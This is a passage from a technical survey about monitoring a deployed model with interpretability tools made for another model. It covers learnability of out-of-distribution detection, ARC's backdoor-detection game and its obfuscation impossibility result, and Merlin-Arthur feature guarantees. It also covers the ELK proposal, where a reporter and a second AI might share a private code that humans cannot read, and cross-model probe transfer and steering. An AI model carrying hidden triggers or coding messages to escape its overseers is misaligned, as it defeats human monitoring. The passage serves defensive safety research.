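The bank could also train a translator to turn A's features into something B can use. Because the translator would do the adapting, its capacity and training data would limit the gain, as would B's ability to use the translated features. The small detector beside B has fewer obstacles, because the bank trains it after the dictionary arrives and it can learn a weight for each feature it receives.

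## When a limited detector can be guaranteed to work

The bank has to train its detector on messages customers have already sent, but wants it to flag kinds of message nobody has sent yet. Standard learning theory offers no guarantee for these. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out what a learner can achieve without seeing any unfamiliar examples.

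### Learning from familiar inputs alone

In their setting, a learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $K$ familiar classes. At test time an unknown share $\pi$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the correct answer for all of these is an extra class, $K+1$. The learner picks a rule $h$ from a fixed set $\mathcal H$. If $R_{in}$ is the rule's average loss on familiar inputs and $R_{out}$ its average loss on unfamiliar ones, its total risk is

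$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{in}(h) + \pi\,R_{out}(h)$$

Detection is *learnable* if the expected risk of the rule the learner chooses approaches that of the best rule in $\mathcal H$ as $n$ grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If every combination is allowed, no learner can do this unless all the rules in $\mathcal H$ flag the same inputs. To see why, suppose the only message is "How much can I take at once?", sent both by customers asking about withdrawals and by strangers asking about a medicine. The best rule accepts the message if $\pi$ is below one half and flags it otherwise. The learner's examples don't depend on $\pi$, so neither does the probability $q$ that it accepts the message. Its excess risk is $1-q$ when $\pi$ is 0 and approaches $q$ as $\pi$ approaches 1. Either $q$ or $1-q$ is at least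 one half, however many examples the learner has.

Detection can still be unlearnable even if no input is ever both familiar and unfamiliar. The *VC dimension* of a set of yes/no rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a set of rules with a finite VC dimension is normally learnable. But Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable with a finite VC dimension if some rules accept infinitely many inputs as familiar and every input has at least one rule that flags it as unfamiliar. For standard fully connected networks, they find that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

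The requirement that the set of rules be large enough is severe. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also proves that, with one familiar class and finitely many inputs, the set must contain every possible rule except perhaps the one that flags everything. For a detector that reads ten on/off features, there are 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ possible rules for sorting them into familiar and unfamiliar.

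A guarantee is much easier to obtain when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the inputs fill a closed and bounded region, and the familiar classes are learnable in the ordinary sense. Then a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. With enough examples, nearly every familiar input is close to one of them, while every unfamiliar input is still more than $\tau$ away.

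Fang and colleagues also give a more general condition, *compatibility*, which is necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and inputs are bounded. For any tolerance, $\mathcal H$ must contain a single rule that is within that tolerance of both the best on familiar inputs and the best on unfamiliar ones, whatever the unfamiliar distribution. The single-message example violates this condition because the best rule for customers accepts the message, while the best rule for strangers flags it.

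Their theorems aren't about interpretability, but they indicate what the bank would need from A's dictionary. Most usefully, the dictionary could supply the gap by providing coordinates in which unfamiliar messages lie far from familiar ones, even if the raw texts look alike. On/off features would also make the number of possible inputs finite. But features can also remove a separation. If a question about a withdrawal limit and a question about a maximum dose activate the same features, a detector that receives only the features can't tell them apart, and the first impossibility result applies again. The bank can't test for a gap in advance, since that would take examples of the messages it has never seen. It would have to rely on the research system's results with other data.

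*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the case. The paper shows that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. For the bank, this would mean that a detector could eventually succeed, but no fixed number of messages would be sure to be enough.

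### The backdoor game

The bank also wants to know when B's answers go wrong. A detector for this has an additional source of evidence, because it can examine the function that produced the answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an extreme version of the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. In their version someone has altered a function so that it misbehaves on one particular input, the *trigger*. They define a game for a class $\mathcal F$ of yes/no functions:

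1. An attacker who knows the detector's method chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ on $x^*$ and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the detector receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and the detector accepts or rejects.

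The detector gets the input, the function's answer and a complete description of the function. It can draw random inputs labelled by that function, but it has no clean copy for comparison. The detector wins automatically if it receives a backdoored function that breaks the rules in step 3. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detector wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

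The random trigger matters because without it the two cases can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose each function is a lock that opens for exactly one of about a million codes. If the attacker chose both functions after seeing the trigger, $f$ could be the lock that opens for the trigger and $f^*$ a lock that opens for some other random code. In both cases the detector would then receive a random lock and an unrelated code, and could only guess. In the actual game, the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. To change the answer on a random code, the attacker nearly always has to supply a lock that opens for it, and a detector can catch this by rejecting any code that opens the lock.

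With unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension $d$ of the monitored class:

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

The $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. In the proof, the best confidence lies between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these exceed one half. A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the detector because it restricts the attacker. If the backdoored function agrees with the original almost everywhere, its outputs on random inputs nearly always match the original's. The detector can use these input-output pairs to predict the original's output on the suspect input, and reject the input if the actual output differs.

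One example is the class of functions with a single cut-off, which return yes for inputs at or above the cut-off and no for inputs below it. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, rounded to $n$ binary digits because the theorem concerns strings of $n$ bits. The VC dimension is 1, since these functions can return either answer for any one number, but none can return yes for a number and no for a larger one, such as 0.3 and 0.6.

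Suppose the detector receives such a function and the input 0.62. It draws 1,000 random numbers and labels them by running the function. These labels determine the answer for 0.62 unless it falls between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Of the 1,001 numbers, including the input, at most two are the nearest to the cut-off on their side, so a random input falls in this gap with a probability of at most 2/1,001. If the detector tosses a coin in that case, its error rate is at most 1/1,001. This matches the general bound of $d/m$ for $m-1$ samples that Christiano and colleagues use.

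Now let $\varepsilon$ be 1 in 5,000. If the function has a backdoor, there is up to a 20% chance that the 1,000 samples include an altered answer, which could make the prediction wrong. The detector therefore repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 repetitions, it wins with a probability of at least $1 - 3/1{,}001 - \tfrac12 e^{-10}$, or about 99.7%. This takes two million samples, but the detector can label them itself.

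In this example the detector wins mainly because the trigger is random. To change the answer at the trigger, the attacker must move the cut-off past it, which also changes every answer in between. The change stays within $\varepsilon$ only if the trigger is among the closest 1 in 5,000 inputs on either side of the cut-off. The attacker therefore has no valid move at least 99.96% of the time, and a detector that accepts everything would win at least 99.98% of games.

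A table of 1,000 unrelated yes/no answers is at the other extreme, with a VC dimension of 1,000. If the attacker fills in the table at random and then flips the answer for the trigger, only 1 in 1,000 answers changes and the result is another random table, so no detector can do better than guessing.

A large language model is more like the table than the cut-off. If the class containing B had a VC dimension of one billion, the proven guarantee would be better than chance only for backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 30 billion.

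V-information and the results of Fang and colleagues restrict the rules available to the detector, whereas the bound above restricts the complexity of the monitored function and lets the detector compute anything. A low VC dimension therefore helps if it describes the monitored function, but if it describes the detector's own rules, it is one of the conditions of an impossibility theorem. An artefact can reduce the computation the detector needs, but it can't make B simpler. Even if a research group showed that a much simpler function approximates B well on banking questions, a rare fault could lie in the part that the approximation leaves out.

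### Detectors with limited time

The general strategy behind the VC bound takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider detectors that run in *polynomial time*, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of $1/\delta$. A class is *efficiently defendable* if such a detector reaches any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, with "small enough" also defined by a polynomial.

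If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the class is efficiently defendable. The detector uses that algorithm to make its predictions, then votes as before. The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues build a class of $2^n$ random-looking functions in this model that no fast algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid backdoor and the detector wins by accepting everything. In a less trivial variant, each function may have one exception written into it. A valid backdoor then always exists, but the detector can read the function's description and check whether the suspect input is the exception.

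Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the detector can run the tree once and reject if the path to the leaf is too long. For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and $\delta$ = 1%, it rejects when the path tests 17 or more different bits. In a clean tree, at most 1% of random inputs follow such paths, because there are at most 1,000 of them and each receives fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs.

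The backdoored tree must use a long path for the trigger, since a short one would affect too many inputs. If the trigger's path tests $a$ bits in the original tree and $b$ bits in the altered one, at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs reaches the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. This fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $a + b$ must be large. The trigger was random, so $a$ is probably small and $b$ is probably large. Christiano and colleagues call checking the path's length a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function reached its answer and needs no other inputs. It supports reading a model's internals, and it closely resembles the anomaly detectors that researchers have since tried on neural networks.

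An example by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual internal events can still fail. The original function answers yes if the last two of $n$ bits are both 1. The altered function differs on a single input, but Read writes it as a nested formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a monitor that checks each gate for rare inputs finds nothing. The altered function can also be written as "the last two bits are 1, or the first $n-1$ bits are all 1". With $n = 21$, the second part is true for only about one random input in a million, so it is an obvious warning sign when it is true. A research system that supplied this rewritten formula would add no information in Shannon's sense, but a simple monitor would then be enough.

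Under two cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits isn't efficiently defendable, which means an attacker free to use any such circuit can keep a fast detector from doing noticeably better than a coin toss. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be obfuscated so well that no fast algorithm can distinguish two versions with the same behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) has a similar limit, because its defence theorem assumes a polynomial-time learner, and this assumption fails for classes rich enough to represent one-way functions.

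The detector in this proof has no information about how the function was made. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would easily find the trigger if it had the secret key used to construct the function. A research system with access to B's training data and process might provide comparable information. A's dictionary can't provide this information because the group that built it never saw B being trained.

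The guarantees also depend on how well the game describes real faults. ARC was motivated by *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training but differently when cues of training are absent. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC warns that the strength of this analogy limits what the theorems can show. When a fault comes from ordinary training, nobody draws its trigger at random, and the cut-off example shows how much a guarantee can depend on that random draw. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process produced the fault. They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better, but have few examples of them.

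Encryption usually takes a large circuit, so the negative result might not apply to small ones. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), considers the case where researchers understand a model's high-level circuit but not all of its parts. It represents the model as a small circuit that calls *heuristic functions*, whose inner workings remain unexplained. For example, "Pass the message to a person if the fraud feature is on and the lost-card feature is off" would be a tiny circuit that calls two such functions. AISI poses the open question of whether the known hardness results for detecting backdoors would change under this assumption. A small top-level circuit would be too small to perform encryption, but the heuristic functions it calls might still do so. To help the bank, a positive result would therefore have to restrict the features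 as well as the rule that combines them.

### Whether the maker of the features must be trusted

So far the research system has been honest, though not always helpful. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study what a classifier can conclude from features chosen by an untrusted party. Their classifier, Arthur, receives only part of the input when it classifies. One feature selector, Merlin, picks a part that should lead Arthur to the correct class, while another, Morgana, picks a part that should lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the feature, and may answer "don't know".

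Morgana is needed because high accuracy alone doesn't show that the features are informative. Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn this convention and classify every picture correctly, even though sea and sky themselves carry no information about the class. Morgana could then fool him by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. To prevent this, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both patches, and Merlin has to switch to features that distinguish the classes.

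Two measurable rates express how well this works. *Completeness* is the probability that Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's features, at least $1-\epsilon_c$ in each class. *Soundness* means that Morgana rarely gets Arthur to name the wrong class, with a probability of at most $\epsilon_s$ in either class. From these, Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the *precision* of Merlin's features. To compute precision, one takes the feature Merlin picks for a random input, finds all inputs that contain it, and records the share that belongs to the same class. The average of this share is $P_M$, and

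$$P_M \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares Morgana with Merlin by measuring how often Morgana exploits one of Merlin's convincing features when the input contains one. Morgana only has to be about as capable as Merlin, not perfect.

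The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, is the *asymmetric feature correlation*. It is large if a set of features is spread over many inputs in one class and concentrated in a few inputs in the other. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. The other class has six pictures with one of those fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Merlin can send fruit for the first class and fish for the second, and Morgana can exploit this on only two of the fourteen pictures. Yet each fruit and fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%, no better than chance.

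The table below shows how the guarantee varies with $\kappa$, assuming two equally common classes, 95% completeness, $\epsilon_s$ = 1% and an equally capable Morgana. The last column converts precision into mutual information with the class, which can be at most 1 bit.

| $\kappa$ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 85% | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 44% | none |

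Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that a given dataset has a small $\kappa$. They prove only that $\kappa$ can't exceed the largest number of features in any one input. If Merlin sends the bank's detector one feature per message, and A's dictionary has up to 100 active features on a message, $\kappa$ could be as high as 100. At that value, $\epsilon_s$ would have to fall to 0.01% to restore the 94% guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that it would be computationally hard for Merlin to find a feature set that exploits a large $\kappa$.

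The theory also assumes exactly two classes and one true class per input. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the framework and replaces raw pixels with concept encodings, which are closer to an SAE dictionary, but it restates the guarantees only for the two-class case.

Wäldchen and colleagues used census data to train a classifier that accepted only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing the "sex" entry. When they ignored soundness, Merlin hid the entry and signalled sex through other columns, showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the "sex" entry again. A higher penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped working. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound was always below the measured precision, slightly below it for large image patches and far below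 it for very small ones.

Arthur was trained against both selectors in these experiments, so the results describe a user that adapts to its features. The bound holds for any classifier, including a fixed one, because both rates can be measured on test data. But a fixed classifier that never learned to output "don't know" would probably have poor soundness, which would make the guarantee weak. Like an estimate of V-information, the guarantee also covers only the distribution the test data came from, so it wouldn't extend to new kinds of messages.

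### A reporter that must be useful to a second AI

An artefact can also be a set of answers in plain language. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the predicted video looks fine. To predict that video, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The aim is to train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

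Humans can check the answers only in easy cases, where two very different reporters do equally well. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms, while a *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video. The two have the same training loss if the human labels contain no mistakes, and mistakes would favour the simulator. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the answer matters most.

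One proposal for favouring the translator rewards the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The second AI would be too limited to work out the facts from the video and the plan by itself, and would have to use the reporter's answers in a task whose result can be checked. The human simulator's answers add little to what the video already shows, while the translator's answers reveal the tampering. The proposal resembles Pfau's scheme, in which a research agent earns its reward by helping an execution agent. In terms of V-information, limiting the second AI ensures that it has something to gain from the reporter's answers.

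The objection is that the reporter and the second AI may settle on a private code. The reporter could answer "The diamond is safe" when it is and "The diamond is quite safe" when it is gone. The second AI would learn the difference and perform well, but a person reading the answers could not tell whether the diamond was still there. The patches of sea and sky are a simple case of this. Freezing the second AI would stop it from learning new conventions, but the reporter could still adapt to any odd associations it already had.

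Adding Morgana to this arrangement would not by itself make it safe. In the Merlin-Arthur game, both selectors must choose something that is present in the input, so Morgana cannot make certain false claims. A rival reporter that writes free text could send any sentence, including the code words for the wrong answer. Unless the second AI could check the claims, its only safe reply would be "don't know". Features from A's dictionary are easier to check, because the bank can run A on the message and confirm that the feature is active.

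## Experiments that carry features and monitors from one model to another

To monitor B's activations as well as the text, the bank would have to use a tool that the research group built for A. Researchers have tried this on pairs of open models, leaving both models' weights unchanged, as in the bank's case.

### Why a copied probe fails

A probe's weights usually can't be copied from one model to another because models differ in width, but Bakker and Louizos had one pair for which they fit. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. Probes trained to recognise unsafe answers in one model had an average AUROC of 49.7% on the other, about the same as guessing. On trivia questions, copied probes averaged 48.0%, compared with 96.6% for probes used on the model they were trained on. Individual trivia results ranged from 19.6% to 69.5%, so some copied probes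 ranked most cases the wrong way round.

A probe's weights don't carry over because the two models' axes don't match. Suppose models A and B each have activations with two entries, and we run two anchor texts through both, a lost-card report and a loan application. In A, the anchors' activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new message about a stolen card gives (0.8, 0.6). In B, the anchors' activations are (0, 2) and (5, 0), and the new message gives (2.8, 4). A probe for card problems that subtracts the second entry from the first correctly gives the new message a positive score in A, 0.2, but a negative score in B, −1.2.

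The angles that relative representations use hardly change between A and B. In A, the new message is 37° from the lost-card anchor and 53° from the loan anchor; in B, these angles are 35° and 55°. A probe that subtracts the first angle from the second gives 16° in A and 20° in B, so the same rule works for both, even though B swaps the axes and stretches the vectors.

### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos call a probe that reads such angles an *anchored probe*. Their main version joins the activations from all layers into one vector, which has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. They do not rescale the layers before joining them, so layers with longer activation vectors influence the angles more. Using validation data to choose a single layer for each model was not consistently better.

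The main tests used six models with three to eight billion parameters: two from the Llama family, three from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Mistral-7B. Each model served as B in turn, with the other five as candidates for A. Bakker and Louizos report the average over the five transferred linear probes ("direct") and the result of the single probe that did best on the other four labelled models ("calibrated").

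The probes had three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** The probe reads the activation just before the model answers a multiple-choice question and predicts the correct option. Each of three datasets has 783 to 1,000 questions and supplies 300 anchors.
- **Safety.** Each model answers 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which consists of real user conversations. The probe predicts whether Llama-Guard-3-8B will label the answer unsafe. There are 600 anchors.
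- **Mathematics.** The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the finished solution will be correct. Several of the six models solved too few problems, so this test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The trivia rows are for questions with two options.

| Task | Standard probe trained on B | Anchored probe trained on B | Direct transfer from A | Calibrated transfer from A |
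|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (trivia) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| MMLU (trivia) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| SciQ (trivia) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

Replacing thousands of raw entries with a few hundred angles reduces a probe's performance only slightly when the probe stays on its own model. Moving the probe to another model hardly affects performance on MMLU and SciQ but reduces it considerably on TruthfulQA and BeaverTails. In mathematics, a calibrated probe from another model did as well as a standard probe trained on B itself.

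Bakker and Louizos summarise these losses as the share of above-chance performance that survives the move:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{trained on B}} - 0.5}$$

With calibration, average retention is 90.7% for correct trivia answers, 85.0% for safety, 88.1% for mathematics, and 99.1% for an easier trivia task, predicting which option the model itself will choose. The claim that transferred probes keep at least 85% is based on these averages, and retention on single datasets can be lower. It is 81% on BeaverTails and, by the same formula, 59% on two-option TruthfulQA.

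The losses are larger at a fixed false-positive rate, the measure that matters more to the bank. When BeaverTails probes are allowed to flag 10% of safe answers, a probe trained on B catches 82.0% of the unsafe ones, and a calibrated probe from another model catches 63.5%. On Toxic-chat the figures are 65.9% and 53.0%. Among 1,000 conversations of which 40 are unsafe, the transferred BeaverTails probe would catch about 25 unsafe conversations and also flag 96 safe ones. The bank would also need a sample of harmless conversations with B to find the threshold that gives a 10% rate.

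The choice of labels also limits the conclusions. Llama Guard assigns its labels from the text, so the safety tests show that a probe can imitate a text classifier with little compute, but not that it can catch a fault that B's text conceals. In the mathematics test, the label depends on whether B will go on to solve the problem, which is closer to B's own computation. Even there, a probe could partly succeed by recognising problems that are hard for every model.

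### Where anchored probes fail

On BeaverTails, probes transferred from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B but not the other way. Llama's probes reached an AUROC of 82.9% on Mistral, while Mistral's reached 42.9% on Llama, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's probes also transferred poorly to most other models on this dataset. Mistral gave unsafe answers 12.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% to 6.6% for the other models, but Bakker and Louizos don't think this alone explains the failure, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unsafe answers are.

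On two-option TruthfulQA, most of the performance lost in transfer came from Llama-3.2-3B. All five probes transferred to it performed near chance, although a probe trained on it worked well. This model also answered the questions least accurately, at 55.8%. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, transferred probes worked better when the receiving model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.976. A test within the Llama family showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter model reached 94.8%, close to the 96.0% of the large model's own probe. A probe moved the other way scored 50.5%.

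Bakker and Louizos then applied the probes to models from families that had not been used to choose them. Trivia probes did at least as well as before, averaging 90.2% to 94.4%. On Toxic-chat, the probes scored 87.6% for OLMo-3-7B, 72.6% for Gemma-3-12B and 66.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In mathematics, the transferred probe scored 52.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own angles scored 78.7%, so the angles contained information that the fixed probe could not use without retraining.

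The bank would like to know in advance whether transfer will fail in its case. The measures of geometric similarity that Bakker and Louizos tried did not predict this reliably. For example, agreement between two models' anchor-to-anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with transfer performance. B's accuracy is a much better guide, but measuring it requires labels, so the bank would still need some labelled examples to find out whether an anchored probe works on B, even though the probe can run without labels from B.

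Probes transfer less well when the data also changes, because the anchors come from the data the research group used. When both the model and the dataset changed, calibrated probes scored 65.1% from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 79.6% in the other direction. Toxic-chat messages lay slightly further from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails prompts did from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor, which suggests that the curated prompts covered real conversations poorly. Mixing unlabelled anchors from both datasets improved recall from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat but didn't raise AUROC overall. Adding more anchors didn't help consistently, and on trivia, 100 anchors did about as well as 400.

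### When the monitored model is updated

The bank won't change B, but its provider might replace B with a slightly different version. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. They froze the probes and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught them to refuse unsafe requests. Standard probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 percentage points of AUROC on the smaller model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the larger one. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the larger one.

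Much of the anchored probes' robustness may come from combining layers rather than from using angles, since the standard probes read only one layer at a time. Anchored probes that also read a single layer lost more than standard probes on the larger model, in one setting 13.0 points compared with 8.1. Recomputing the anchor activations with the updated model was not reliably better than keeping the old ones.

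### Learned translators

The alternative to anchors is to train a translator from B's activations to A's while keeping A, B and the probe fixed. In *Beyond Token Probes* (2025), Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues proposed ACT-ViT, which Bakker and Louizos consider the closest earlier system for monitoring across models. It gives each language model, including any added later, its own linear adapter, which passes the model's activations to a shared network trained on labelled activations from several models.

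Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a separate translator, called MATCHA, for each ordered pair of models. Earlier methods usually matched each layer of A with the layer at the same relative depth in B. MATCHA instead learns a weighted mixture of B's layers for each layer of A. Let $X$ be the table of B's activations for one text, with one row per layer. The translated table $\hat Y$ is

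$$\tilde X = \alpha(X)\,X, \qquad \alpha(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,K(X)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \hat Y = \tilde X W + \mathrm{FF}(\tilde X W)$$

Each row of $\alpha(X)$ contains the shares that B's layers contribute to one layer of A, and the shares add up to 1. For example, the mixture for layer 10 of A might be 20% of B's layer 11, 50% of layer 12 and 30% of layer 13. $Q$ holds one learned vector of length $d$ for each layer of A, and $K(X)$ is computed from B's activations, so the shares can vary with the text. The matrix $W$ and the small network FF then convert the mixture to A's coordinates. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat Y$ and A's real activations on the same text. The text comes from LIMA, a set of 1,030 training conversations, and needs no labels.

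Sudakov and colleagues tested MATCHA on the 42 ordered pairs of seven models with one to eight billion parameters. They checked whether the real activation of A closest to the translated one came from the same prompt. It did for 81% to 85% of test prompts, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 69% to 76% when layers were matched by relative depth. MATCHA did worse when it could use only one layer of B for each layer of A, and also when it used the same shares for every text.

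The monitoring test used a probe trained on A to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions and applied it to B's translated activations. The AUROC was 68.3% for models of similar size, 69.3% when B was smaller and 65.8% when B was larger. The best other translator scored 64.7%, 66.4% and 65.4% in the same cases, and the last difference is within the variation between training runs. Accurate translation of activations in general therefore didn't produce a strong monitor here. At 68.3%, the probe still ranked nearly a third of the pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer in the wrong order.

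Translating directly between seven models requires 42 translators, one for each ordered pair. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) reduce this number by connecting every model to a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model $m$ has an encoder $E_m$ into the space and a decoder $D_m$ out of it, so $D_A(E_B(h_B(x)))$ translates model B's activation $h_B(x)$ into model A's coordinates. They trained the space on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, using activations from 1.42 million token positions in web text, instructions, code and mathematics. The training objective rewarded reconstructing each model's activations faithfully, translating accurately between models, and placing different models' activations for the same text close together in the shared space.

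They then froze the space and added OLMo-2-7B by training only its own linear maps. In normalised units, the new model's loss is

$$L_B = \mathbb E_x\Big[\lVert D_B(E_B(h_B(x))) - h_B(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert E_B(h_B(x)) - c(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $c(x)$ is the average position that the four existing models give to the text $x$. The first term preserves B's information and the second puts it in the agreed place. Nothing that already exists in the shared space has to change. With 10,000 unlabelled text positions, OLMo's activations matched the right text in the other models 99.6% of the time, and 100,000 positions brought no real improvement.

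Probes trained on the four original models worked on OLMo without adjustment. Their average AUROC over nine properties was 96.6% on the original models and 95.9% on OLMo. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from easy comparisons. For example, the toxic texts were online comments and the non-toxic ones came from a news dataset, so a probe could score well by detecting news text. The comparison of harmful and harmless requests is more convincing because both came from one dataset, and there the shared probe reached 97.0% on OLMo. Its score on social bias fell to 85.3%, compared with 95.6% or more on the original models.

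Kim and colleagues also used the shared space to apply an existing *natural-language autoencoder*, an explainer model that describes activations in text, to other models. The explainer was built for Qwen2.5-7B, so they connected that model to the space and translated the other models' activations into Qwen2.5-7B's coordinates, leaving the explainer unchanged. A text classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations identified which of the nine properties a text belonged to in 95.3% of cases. With translated activations, it was right in 88.2% to 94.4% of cases for the four original models and 84.9% for OLMo, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An explainer can therefore be useful for a model it was not built for, at least for broad subject matter.

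These results apply to models that passed a compatibility test. Before building the shared space, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often it matched the right text among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and only the high scorers were used. The test needs no labels, which is useful for the bank, but passing it shows only that the two models' activations correspond in general, not that a particular monitor will work. Mapping activations into the shared space and back also lost information. OLMo's activations kept only 73% of their variance, probably because they have more dimensions than the space, and a rare fault could lie in the part that was lost.

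The methods ask for different things from B:

| Method | Unlabelled text to run through B | What has to be trained for B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored probes (Bakker and Louizos) | 300–600 anchor texts | Nothing |
| MATCHA (Sudakov and colleagues) | About 1,000 conversations, also run through A | One translator from B to A, and another from A to B for steering |
| Shared space (Kim and colleagues) | 10,000–100,000 text positions, also run through the models already connected | One linear encoder and one linear decoder |

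The scores don't establish which method is best, because each group used its own tasks and models.

### Steering a second model

A monitor only watches B. To constrain B, the bank would have to change what B does. Sudakov and colleagues tested this with *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They took the difference between A's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, a direction that affects whether a model refuses. If $T_{B\to A}$ and $T_{A\to B}$ are the two translators and $S_A$ is the steering step built for A, the transferred step is approximately

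$$S_B(X) \approx T_{A\to B}\big(S_A(T_{B\to A}(X))\big)$$

In practice, they translated only the change back and added it to B's own activations. This probably limits the damage from translation errors, since the rest of B's activations stay unchanged.

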